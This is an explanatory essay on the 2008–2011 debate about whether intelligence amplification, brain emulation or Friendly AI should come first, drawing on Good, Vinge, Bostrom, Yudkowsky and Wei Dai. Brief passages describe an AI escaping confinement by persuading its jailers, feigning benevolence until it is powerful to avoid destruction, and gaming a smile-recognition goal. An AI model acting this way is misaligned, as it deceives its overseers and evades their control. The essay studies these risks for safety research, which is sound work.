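# Intelligence amplification, whole brain emulation and Friendly AI: the singularity strategies debated around LessWrong in 2008–2011

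## The question of which technology should come first

The technological singularity is the hypothetical arrival of intelligence well above the human level, together with the changes that would follow. Between 2008 and 2011, a small group of writers argued about how to make it turn out well. They met on two blogs, at a Californian non-profit and at a research group in Oxford. Most of them assumed that smarter-than-human minds were possible and that the first ones could do enormous damage. They disagreed about which technology should come first. Some wanted to make people smarter before anyone built a powerful AI, and some wanted to copy human brains into software. Others, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to work out directly how to build a safe AI.

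Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote regularly on LessWrong, asked in 2011 in what direction "we" should nudge the future "to maximize the chances and impact of a positive Singularity". By "we" he meant the two organisations, the readers of LessWrong and people who thought like them. He had considered asking what quest to take on to save the world, which he took to be how Yudkowsky would instinctively frame the question, but he worried that thinking in quests encourages people to show off more than to plan. He leaned towards producing more geniuses before anyone builds AI.

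Nearly all the participants shared Wei Dai's assumption that a world with nothing smarter than present-day humans could not last. He thought that, given enough time, either a superintelligence with the wrong goals would appear or civilisation would collapse, so humanity would sooner or later want at least one superintelligence with the right goals. The participants therefore considered delay an option, but not a permanent halt. Readers who think a permanent halt is feasible will find much of the later argument irrelevant.

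### Three routes

Intelligence amplification means making people smarter through drugs, genetics, surgery or brain-computer links. The examples in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the Californian non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute, suggest that the evidence for it was thin. Researchers had produced mice with unusually good memories by over-expressing a single gene, NR2B, and implants had restored some hearing to deaf people and partial sight to blind people, but neither result had made a healthy person smarter.

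Proposals of this kind are usually stated in IQ points. Test makers scale IQ so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. If scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, about one person in 740 reaches 145 and about one in 20 million reaches 180, which would have been a few hundred people worldwide in 2011.

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a particular brain and running a software model faithful enough to behave as that brain would. The model would start with the abilities of its original, but its owners could back it up, run many copies in parallel and speed it up. MIRI suggests a speed-up of a million and adds that such a mind could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. The 31-year figure is too high by a factor of about a thousand, though no argument in the debate depended on it. At a million times human speed,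 the mind would do about eleven and a half days of thinking in one second, and a year of thinking in about 31 seconds.

The remaining route is de novo AI, which is designed from scratch rather than copied from a brain. Its advocates in this debate wanted a Friendly AI, the period's name for a superintelligent AI whose goals reliably preserve what humans value. They called the opposite unfriendly AI, whether it was malicious or merely indifferent. MIRI argues that Friendly AI is harder than it sounds because a superintelligence could reach its goals by methods nobody foresaw, and would act on the goals its designers wrote down, even if they had meant something else. If told to maximise human happiness, it might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars because that was easier than building a world they would enjoy.

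The order mattered because the first technology to succeed changes who builds the next one, how fast they work and what they want. If amplification comes first, the people who design AI will be smarter than today's researchers and have more or less ordinary human motives. But genetic methods are slow, since a child takes about twenty years to become a scientist, and less careful people can keep building AI in the meantime.

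If emulation comes first, copies of a few scanned researchers may build the next technology. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a person would experience 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. Its values would be those of the person scanned, as far as the copying was accurate, so the choice of volunteers would be important. Inheriting human values is an advantage over de novo AI, because MIRI sees no reason to expect human-like motives in any superintelligent machine except an emulation.

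If de novo AI comes first, today's humans must design it without help from enhanced humans or emulations, and everything afterwards depends on the goals they give it. Their room for error depends on how quickly the AI improves. Writers in the debate used "hard takeoff" for a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that is too fast for outsiders to respond. In that case the first success settles the outcome, and the other two routes matter only if the AI permits them. If the rise is slow, people have time to correct errors, and smarter humans or emulations could still catch up.

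### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The idea that the first such machine might determine everything that follows goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the core of it in a text Good wrote in 1959. In the better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any process in which a mind repeatedly and rapidly improves itself or its successors.

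Good's chapter opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought one would probably be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer on the method, since he expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI systems of the 2020s are artificial neural networks.

The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

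1. AI will exist before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. The defeaters and the intervals matter most for the strategic question because deliberate effort might change them.

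Chalmers supports the first step partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would count as AI. An intelligence explosion could therefore start from an emulated brain as well as from an AI designed from scratch. The third step is weaker, because Good's reasoning shows that each generation could improve on the last but not by how much. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the series levels off well short of AI++.

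Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which needs no gain in intelligence at all. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work by its designers, and the designers are themselves human-level AIs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

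after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Physics does not, though it may allow speeds far beyond the human. The distinction bears directly on emulations, which promise speed well before they promise anything smarter.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and MIRI both leave out the proviso when they quote this sentence, but Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good did not develop the proviso further, and Friendly AI research is, more or less, an attempt to find out what would make it true.

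Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, prepared his essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

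In a separate section of the essay, Vinge argued that intelligence amplification was probably a much easier road than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, and extending that mind should be simpler than understanding it and then building a new one. Most of his examples were computing projects. He wanted chess tournaments open to teams of humans and machines, software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and serious use of the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He also considered a more distant possibility, experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop with a high-bandwidth electronic connection already in place. People in the later debate kept his term, but by 2011 they were more likely to mean drugs or genes by it. Vinge still listed AI and amplification as separate scenarios in his *Talk for Accelerating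 Change 2005*.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly the safer path, but he admitted that he had not. An early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Millions of years of competition have also shaped human instincts, and Vinge allowed that a creature designed from scratch might turn out more benign than one built on that inheritance. This weakens the most natural argument for starting with humans, that their values are at least familiar. People know roughly what an ordinary person wants, but history gives little guidance on what that person would do with several times everyone else's ability.

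Vinge also did not think that speed alone was worth much. He suggested that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. But he thought speed was enough to make confinement hopeless, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers will find some helpful advice that happens to set him free. He also held that the singularity could not be prevented, since a country that outlawed such machines would only ensure that another built them first. People could still choose the starting conditions, though. He compared this to setting off an avalanche and conceded that the right "guiding nudge" might not be clear, which was the question Wei Dai was asking eighteen years later.

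The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this idea into a policy in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that a ban on a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably be breached. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order, so he proposed "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons. Yudkowsky had sketched something similar in 2001 under the name "selective support".

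Bostrom, later known for his warnings about AI, wanted superintelligence early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers, above all those of nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would greatly help uploading, which matters if it is important to reach superintelligence by that route. He also saw a strong case for pursuing intelligence augmentation as vigorously as possible.

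The nanotechnology case is easy because only one of the two technologies would help make the other safer. Choosing among the three routes to superintelligence is harder because the benefits are mutual. Smarter humans would presumably be better at making AI safe, and a safe AI would be very good at making humans smarter. Bostrom's principle of comparing sequences therefore can't settle the order without estimates of how hard each technology is to develop and how dangerous the attempt would be.

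### The people and the money

Few people could supply those estimates. Good's article had drawn little interest from his colleagues, and Chalmers observed in 2010 that discussion since then had taken place largely outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at Singularity Institute workshops. An invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 conference had prompted him to think further about the subject. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as the period when the first AI safety organisations appeared, closely connected with transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson had been on the same transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s.

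Hanson taught at George Mason University and had published on the economics of brain emulations since 1994. Yudkowsky was self-taught. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, initially to speed up AI development. He turned to AI's dangers as he came to think that a superintelligence might be hostile to human interests by default. The blog Overcoming Bias started in November 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its best-known writers. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily on reasoning, ethics and AI. In 2009 his posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a group blog open to a wider community, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog.

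Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director from 2004 to 2009, with starting the Singularity Summits, moving the institute to the San Francisco Bay Area and gaining Peter Thiel's support. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $100,000 in February 2006. The Summits were public conferences on the future of AI and related technologies, held every year from 2006 to 2012. Michael Vassar became the institute's president in 2009.

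Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford since 2005, and before that he had been an adviser to the Singularity Institute. In March 2012, the Singularity Institute said that the two were the only major research institutes in the world working largely on existential risk.

GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, kept notes of a conversation with the Singularity Institute that show how small it was. The notes list four full-time employees:

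| Employee | Approximate yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar | $60,000 |
| The chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 |

A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. It gave the fellows room and board and paid some of them $1,500 a month. The institute spent around $500,000 a year in total, including roughly $400,000 on the four salaries and the fellows. These are round figures from a conversation, but they fit what else is known. In its filing for 2009, the institute reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a quarter of a year's spending at that rate. *SIAI Fundraising*, an analysis based mainly on the institute's tax filings, found that Thiel and a few other large donors supplied most of its revenue.

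The institute also published little academic work. In early 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. Most of the argument about the three routes therefore survives in blog posts, comment threads and conference papers, where people often gave only an intuition and a rough probability. Half a million dollars a year could pay for essays, conferences and some mathematics, but not for a brain-scanning programme or a genetics laboratory. This narrowed the institute's options well before it settled its priorities in 2011–2013.

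## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for working on Friendly AI directly

Yudkowsky (2006) argued for working on Friendly AI directly in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He completed the draft in August 2006, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He wrote that, as of January 2006, there were no major works on the subject to cite. Only about five pages of the chapter, 31 to 35 in the draft, compare AI with human intelligence enhancement. This was his term for intelligence amplification, and he also used it for uploading a person and then improving the upload. When Wei Dai looked in 2011 for arguments that AI should come first, he found these pages and was surprised at how few people had made such arguments.

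The comparison depends on two views from earlier in the chapter. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely course (Hanson disagreed), so he expected the first AI past some threshold to determine the outcome for everyone. He also thought a small group should look for tasks that a small group can finish. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. He thought plans needing everybody were unworkable, and plans needing a majority took decades and a lot of luck. "Local" plans need only enough will, talent and money in one place. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but much easier than changing the politics of the world. Making the first AI Friendly is local in this sense. It is also extremely difficult, because someone has to get it right on the first attempt and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

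Yudkowsky thought little would be lost if he was wrong to expect a fast takeoff, because an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence would probably also stay Friendly through a slow climb. A plan that relies on a slow climb could fail if the jump were sudden.

### Why he expected AI before enhanced humans

Yudkowsky asked whether putting enhancement first was possible before he asked whether it was desirable, so as not to become attached to an option that was not really available. He chose a deliberately extreme version. Before anyone develops AI, scientists scan individual people into computers, neuron by neuron, and upgrade them slowly until they are superintelligent. He gave five reasons to doubt that events would happen in that order:

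1. A computer that simulates a brain needs far more computing power than the brain has, because it must reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information.
2. The most probable way to get a good enough scan is molecular nanotechnology, which could probably also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains combined.
3. For some years before anyone can run a scanned brain, researchers will have very detailed pictures of working neural circuits and will be doing their best to understand them.
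4. Nobody can upgrade an upload without knowing in detail what the brain's high-level functions are and how they contribute to intelligence.
5. Natural selection did not build the brain for people to modify. Its parts work within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters is enough to trigger schizophrenia, so an upgraded person might not stay sane.

By the time anyone could upload a person and safely improve the upload, researchers would therefore have much more computing power than AI requires, and probably better cognitive science too. Yudkowsky found it implausible that nobody would have built an AI by then.

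The points about computing power are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues suspected in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), the Singularity Institute's summary of its position, that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". If so, even extremely powerful computers might not lead to AI, and the argument has to rest on what researchers would learn from studying the brain. The nanotechnology point is also uncertain. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that, according to Ralph Merkle, less revolutionary advances in electron microscopy or optical sectioning might be enough to scan a whole brain. In that case, brain scanners could arrive without the extremely powerful desktop computers.

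The argument also has a gap, because it covers only uploads that somebody then upgrades. A plain emulation copies the parts of a brain and, at least in principle, needs no theory of how they contribute to intelligence. Its owners could still run it fast and make many copies. The fourth and fifth reasons do not apply to it, so a reader could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about upgrading and still expect emulations before AI.

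### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky summed up the difficulty with an analogy. He granted that building a Boeing 747 from scratch is not easy, but compared it with upgrading a living bird to match the 747's size and speed. The design of an existing bird would have to be changed in small steps, each of which must work, until it was the design for a bird that could fly at that size and speed. All these changes would then have to be made to an actual living bird without killing or hurting it. He did not claim that this was impossible, only that it would be easier to build the 747 first and then have it, so to speak, upgrade the bird.

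Yudkowsky argues that an engineer enlarging a bird needs to know as much aerodynamics as one designing an aircraft, and must also respect all the constraints of a living body. Starting with an animal that already flies therefore gives the engineer no advantage. Vinge had assumed a similar advantage when he argued that amplification was the easier route because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

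The analogy works well for the constraints but less well for the need for theory. People sometimes get a machine to work by trial and error long before they can explain it. Yudkowsky described this as one path to catastrophe, in which researchers keep adding algorithms that work without deeply understanding the combined system. The neural networks of the 2020s were developed more or less this way, and their developers can explain only part of how they reach their answers. Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would come first has held up well, since very capable AI exists and nobody has uploaded a person or greatly enhanced one, but the developers did not have to understand intelligence before building it.

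### Milder enhancement and its dangers

Yudkowsky knew that he had picked an extreme case. He wrote that part of the technology for upgraded uploads would be enough to add neurons to a living brain, link brains to computers or each other, or build an AI. Some of these are much easier than uploading, but he doubted that the easy ones would matter. Raising an average person to IQ 140 is a different task from raising a Nobel laureate to something beyond human. Caffeine or the drug piracetam may make some people a little smarter, but neither will make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. He argued that unless a technique produces a kind and sane mind smarter than any human, its supporters should ask whether they would do better to find an extremely smart living person and have that person work on the same problem.

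By this reasoning, the ability of the single smartest person is what matters. But research also depends on how many very able people there are to check and extend one another's work. A technology that turned a few hundred people of the highest ability into tens of thousands would help a great deal, even if the smartest person were no smarter than before. Yudkowsky's pages on enhancement do not consider this possibility. Wei Dai later based his own proposal on it.

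Any enhancement strong enough to pass Yudkowsky's test would itself be dangerous. The further an enhancement takes a brain from its natural design, the greater the risk of insanity, and he counted a substantially superhuman person as a global catastrophic risk. His first worry about an evil superhuman was that they might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky granted each side an advantage. A kind human already has all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. An AI's designers can plan for stable self-improvement from the start and leave wide safety margins, which natural selection did not do for the brain. But the AI has this advantage only if its designers know how to provide it, and in 2006 nobody did.

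His last objection was that enhancement would take too long. He feared that the biology would be slow, that regulators would refuse to approve experiments on people, and that augmented humans would still need years to learn their subject, as ordinary geniuses do. He had considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career, and chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive soon enough to affect it.

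### What it would cost to wait

Yudkowsky rejected the idea of leaving Friendly AI alone in the hope that augmented humans would solve it better, because this plan fails catastrophically if enhancement takes longer than AI. He saw only a "relatively small region of possibility" in which deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help, and a large one in which it would be irrelevant or harmful. The table lists the cases.

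| Difficulty of AI compared with enhancement | If people work on Friendly AI now | If people leave it to enhanced humans |
|---|---|---|
| Much harder | Enhanced humans arrive first anyway and inherit some early results, useful or not | No harm done, because enhanced humans have time to do the work |
| About the same | The research may be ready if AI arrives first, but it may also hasten AI's arrival | Could help, if the effort saved brings enhancement forward or keeps AI back |
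| Easier | There is some chance that the first AI is Friendly | AI arrives with nobody prepared, and the wait could be fatal |

Yudkowsky stated what waiting would do in the top and bottom rows. The middle row is an inference from his reasoning, and his small region must lie there. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know which row is true. If the top row is true, a few people will have spent their careers on unnecessary research, but if the bottom row is true and nobody has done the research, everyone may die.

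Yudkowsky was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting humans. He saw many conceivable ways to augment a person, and wrote that if one turned out to be easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter, "I may switch jobs". He agreed that successful enhancement would make Friendly AI easier, and he would have been pleasantly surprised to see augmented humans build a Friendly AI first. But he thought people who wanted this outcome should work hard to speed up enhancement, and wrote that it would be difficult to convince him to slow down.

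By 2023 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards those who favoured enhancing human intelligence. In an interview that year he said that nobody would solve alignment, the later name for the problem of giving an AI the right goals, within a few years. He put his hope in human intelligence enhancement because he thought it had a chance of going right, while an extremely smart AI no longer had a realistic one. He still doubted that genetically engineered humans would arrive in time, and he wanted AI development shut down first. His view of how quickly biological enhancement could arrive had hardly changed since 2006, but he had become less optimistic about Friendly AI.

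### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai replied in 2011 that the word "AI" was ambiguous in Yudkowsky's argument, which compared the difficulty of enhancement with that of AI as though AI were a single technology. Wei Dai distinguished unfriendly AI from Friendly AI, and thought it plausible that the first is about as hard as enhancement and the second much harder. If so, people who attempt Friendly AI will probably not finish in time, and their attempt will do harm by taking effort away from enhancement and making it more likely that unfriendly AI comes first.

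He described several ways this could happen. Many people are naturally competitive, so a serious attempt to build Friendly AI would give them another reason to build AI of their own. Unless the researchers kept nearly perfect secrecy, their ideas and code would leak to people who cared less about safety. The researchers might also build an unfriendly AI by accident, and they would find it hard to campaign for delaying AI while trying to build it.

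A short calculation shows what the two men needed to disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before enhanced humans if nobody works on Friendly AI, and let *d* be the amount by which the work raises that chance, whether through diverted effort or leaked knowledge. Let *q* be the chance that the work makes the first AI Friendly if AI does come first. Let *s* be the chance that enhanced humans bring about a good outcome if they come first. Assume, as Yudkowsky more or less did, that an AI built without any such research ends in disaster. The chance of a good outcome is then

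without the work: (1 − *p*)*s*

with the work: (1 − *p* − *d*)*s* + (*p* + *d*)*q*

and the work improves matters only if

*q* > *ds* / (*p* + *d*).

With invented figures of 50% for both *p* and *s*, work that raises the chance of AI coming first by five percentage points is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4.5% chance of success. If it raises that chance by twenty points, it needs more than about a 14% chance of success. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai could both accept the formula. Wei Dai thought that *q* was low at the current level of human intelligence, even with unlimited money, and that the risk of contributing to unfriendly AI was high. Yudkowsky's argument in the chapter omits *d*.

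The objection is strongest when enhancement has a real chance of coming first. Another participant suspected that unfriendly AI was much easier than enhancement at the level Wei Dai hoped for. That would put *p* in the formula close to 100%, so *d* could hardly grow and even a small chance of success would justify the research. Wei Dai replied to a similar worry that Friendly AI is at least as hard as unfriendly AI, while the difficulty of making people smarter has no logical connection with either. Enhancement could therefore turn out to be the easiest of the three, but the builders of Friendly AI would need either a head start or slow competitors to finish first.

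How much dangerous knowledge the research spreads depends on its subject. One suggestion in the same discussion was that people interested in Friendly AI should keep to topics that help only with safety, such as metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Decision theory, and especially the theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, would help people build any kind of AI. Friendly AI researchers were working on both, among other topics.

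### What Friendly AI research consisted of

Yudkowsky (2001), in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had defined Friendly AI as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because such systems might improve far beyond the human level, he ruled out any design that relies on an AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. To be cautious, he also assumed that nobody could hold an AI back by force, which left giving the AI the right goals as the remaining approach.

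The first difficulty is to choose goals at the right level. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political factions both want fewer road accidents but fight over which side of the road is safer to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller should aim to reduce accidents and find out for itself which side is safer, rather than have either faction's answer built in. He made the same point in the 2006 chapter about programmers who might give an AI the goal of implementing communism or another favourite political system. They would be making a means to human happiness into the AI's goal, so the AI would have no reason to reconsider when that means failed.

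But the goal is hard to specify too. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that their builders should then hard-wire what they had learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky answered with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network classified the researchers' test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the Army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the scenes without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a superintelligence that valued whatever its network classed as a smile might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people,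 so every test would go well until it no longer needed people's cooperation. Hibbard replied that the tank story did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. By then he had replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement help to teach the machine what happiness is.

Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this by introspection, so a programmer who writes a list of good-sounding rules will leave things out without noticing. They suggested designing an AI to learn values from people instead, by observing them, asking them questions or even scanning their brains. They also warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it.

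Giving an AI the right goals does little good if it loses them while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that most goals would be stable if the AI could correctly foresee the effects of its own changes. For example, Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. But foreseeing the effects correctly is difficult, because an AI may need to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic error. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, they survive all the changes only about 37% of the time. To reach 99%, the risk per change must fall to about one in a hundred million, which is far below what ordinary testing could establish.

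This is why the institute was interested in mathematical proof. It hoped to prove what an AI would *try* to do, since the computer chip running it is almost perfectly deterministic. Nobody can prove that the AI will succeed in the outside world, where it may always meet something unexpected. In the institute's example, inspecting the program of the chess computer Deep Blue might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, but could not show that it would beat Kasparov. A theoretical model already existed in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The proofs hold under certain assumptions, and the institute hoped to extend such models step by step to less idealised cases.

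Decision theory, the formal study of how to choose given one's beliefs and goals, mattered for the same reason. An AI whose decision rule predictably gives bad results has reason to replace it, and its designers then lose any guarantee that depended on that rule. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already in them, but players who follow it usually leave with only a thousand dollars. A self-modifying AI that followed causal decision theory and expected to play would rewrite itself to take only the closed box. Researchers therefore looked for a theory that an AI would have no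 reason to replace. Wei Dai proposed one on LessWrong in 2009.

The remaining problem was that human values may be mistaken. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yet most random changes to values would make them worse, so the AI cannot let its values change at random. Their tentative answer was to have the AI do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, could weigh as many moral arguments, and could reflect on and modify themselves as well as it could. They compared this to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

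Yudkowsky had called his version "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. "Extrapolated" refers to what people would wish for if they knew more and thought better, and "coherent" means that the AI should act where different people's improved wishes agree. This described a goal, but nobody knew how to turn it into a program or how far people's improved wishes would agree.

### Why the work had to start early

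Yudkowsky thought that Friendliness had to shape an AI's design from the beginning and could not be added to a finished system. He considered the most powerful techniques of the time unsuitable because neural networks were opaque and evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, did not preserve a goal exactly. In his nightmare scenario, people can combine mature, powerful and public techniques into an unfriendly AI, but cannot build a Friendly one without redoing three decades of work. The success of neural networks has brought the world close to that position.

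Yudkowsky also thought the researchers would take a long time to train. He cited the "ten-year rule", according to which nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies at four but took another thirteen years to compose outstanding ones. The knowledge relevant to Friendly AI was spread across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other subjects, and no university course brought it together. Yudkowsky therefore thought that people who might make progress had to begin full-time study years before they were urgently needed.

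Yudkowsky argued that money could not speed up this work by much. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the result would be a mess of false solutions. He did want considerably more funding, but as multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who had become interested on their own. He answered the objection that too little was known to begin by saying that a problem does not go away because people are unprepared for it.

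The ten-year rule concerns how long one person takes to become an expert. Since a thousand people can train during the same ten years, it implies a lead time of perhaps a decade. Yudkowsky also needed to show that the research itself must take many years in sequence because each result depends on the one before, and he gives little evidence for this in the chapter beyond the general disorder of the field. But even a ten-year lead time weakens the case for waiting to see which row of the table is true, because by the time the answer is clear it may be too late to train anyone.

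Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the plan in a comment to Yudkowsky. As he understood it, the plan was to find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AI. He thought this was risky because solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, and because people working on it without a concrete design would probably miss important things. The second warning has held up quite well. The research on provable self-modification was meant for an AI whose goals its designers could find in its code, but developers in the 2020s cannot locate the goals in a trained neural network.

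## The 2008 Oxford roadmap for whole brain emulation

Yudkowsky's argument against uploading covered only brains that are scanned and then upgraded, so it left open whether unmodified copies might arrive before AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what an unmodified copy would require and when computers might be able to run one. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute.

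Their technical report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The participants included Hanson, Ralph Merkle, who had written an early analysis of the problem in 1989, and several experts on brain scanning. They discussed neuroscience and engineering and left economics, ethics and personal identity for other occasions. Sandberg and Bostrom called the result a first draft. They followed Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. As a result, readers can check many of their claims nearly two decades later.

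### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. They make this exact in a footnote. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O* its output. The brain then follows two rules:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

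*O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system with its own rules, *F* and *G*, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. A program that had learned to answer letters the way a particular person does could be a good simulation of that person without being an emulation.

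This definition is too strict for real brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the copy and the original do different things. But brains work despite being noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then behave in a way the original might have.

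Sandberg and Bostrom's most important claim for the strategic debate is that nobody has to understand the brain as a whole to copy it. Engineers need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, a programmer who writes software to emulate an old computer has to reproduce its processor and memory, but need not know how any particular program works. If the parts and rules are right, intelligence should emerge even if nobody can explain it. They concede that researchers need enough understanding to know which data matter and to tell whether the copy is working.

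Sandberg and Bostrom also describe several degrees of success. A functional emulation would show basic activity such as sleeping and waking. A generic human emulation would have the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an individual one would also keep most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. The debate about which technology should come first depends on the individual kind, because a generic emulation would not have any particular person's training or character. They mostly set aside whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

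### How much detail a copy needs

No computer could track every atom in a brain, so an emulation has to leave out some detail. This works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its larger-scale behavior does not depend on the details left out. In a computer, the details of the electric currents do not affect the logic as long as each bit comes out right, so an emulator can ignore them. Turbulent water has no such separation, because small eddies influence large ones. If the brain resembles turbulent water at every scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom considered whether the brain has scale separation an open scientific question and made answering it one of their milestones.

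The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from high-level modules of thought down to quantum physics. The upper levels require more understanding of the brain and less computing power than the lower ones. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that the right level lay between a spiking network and the metabolome. A spiking network represents when each neuron fires and how strongly it affects the others. Electrophysiology, the next level down, divides each neuron into many small compartments and tracks their voltages, currents and ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave. The metabolome adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought that early emulations might have to model proteins in detail.

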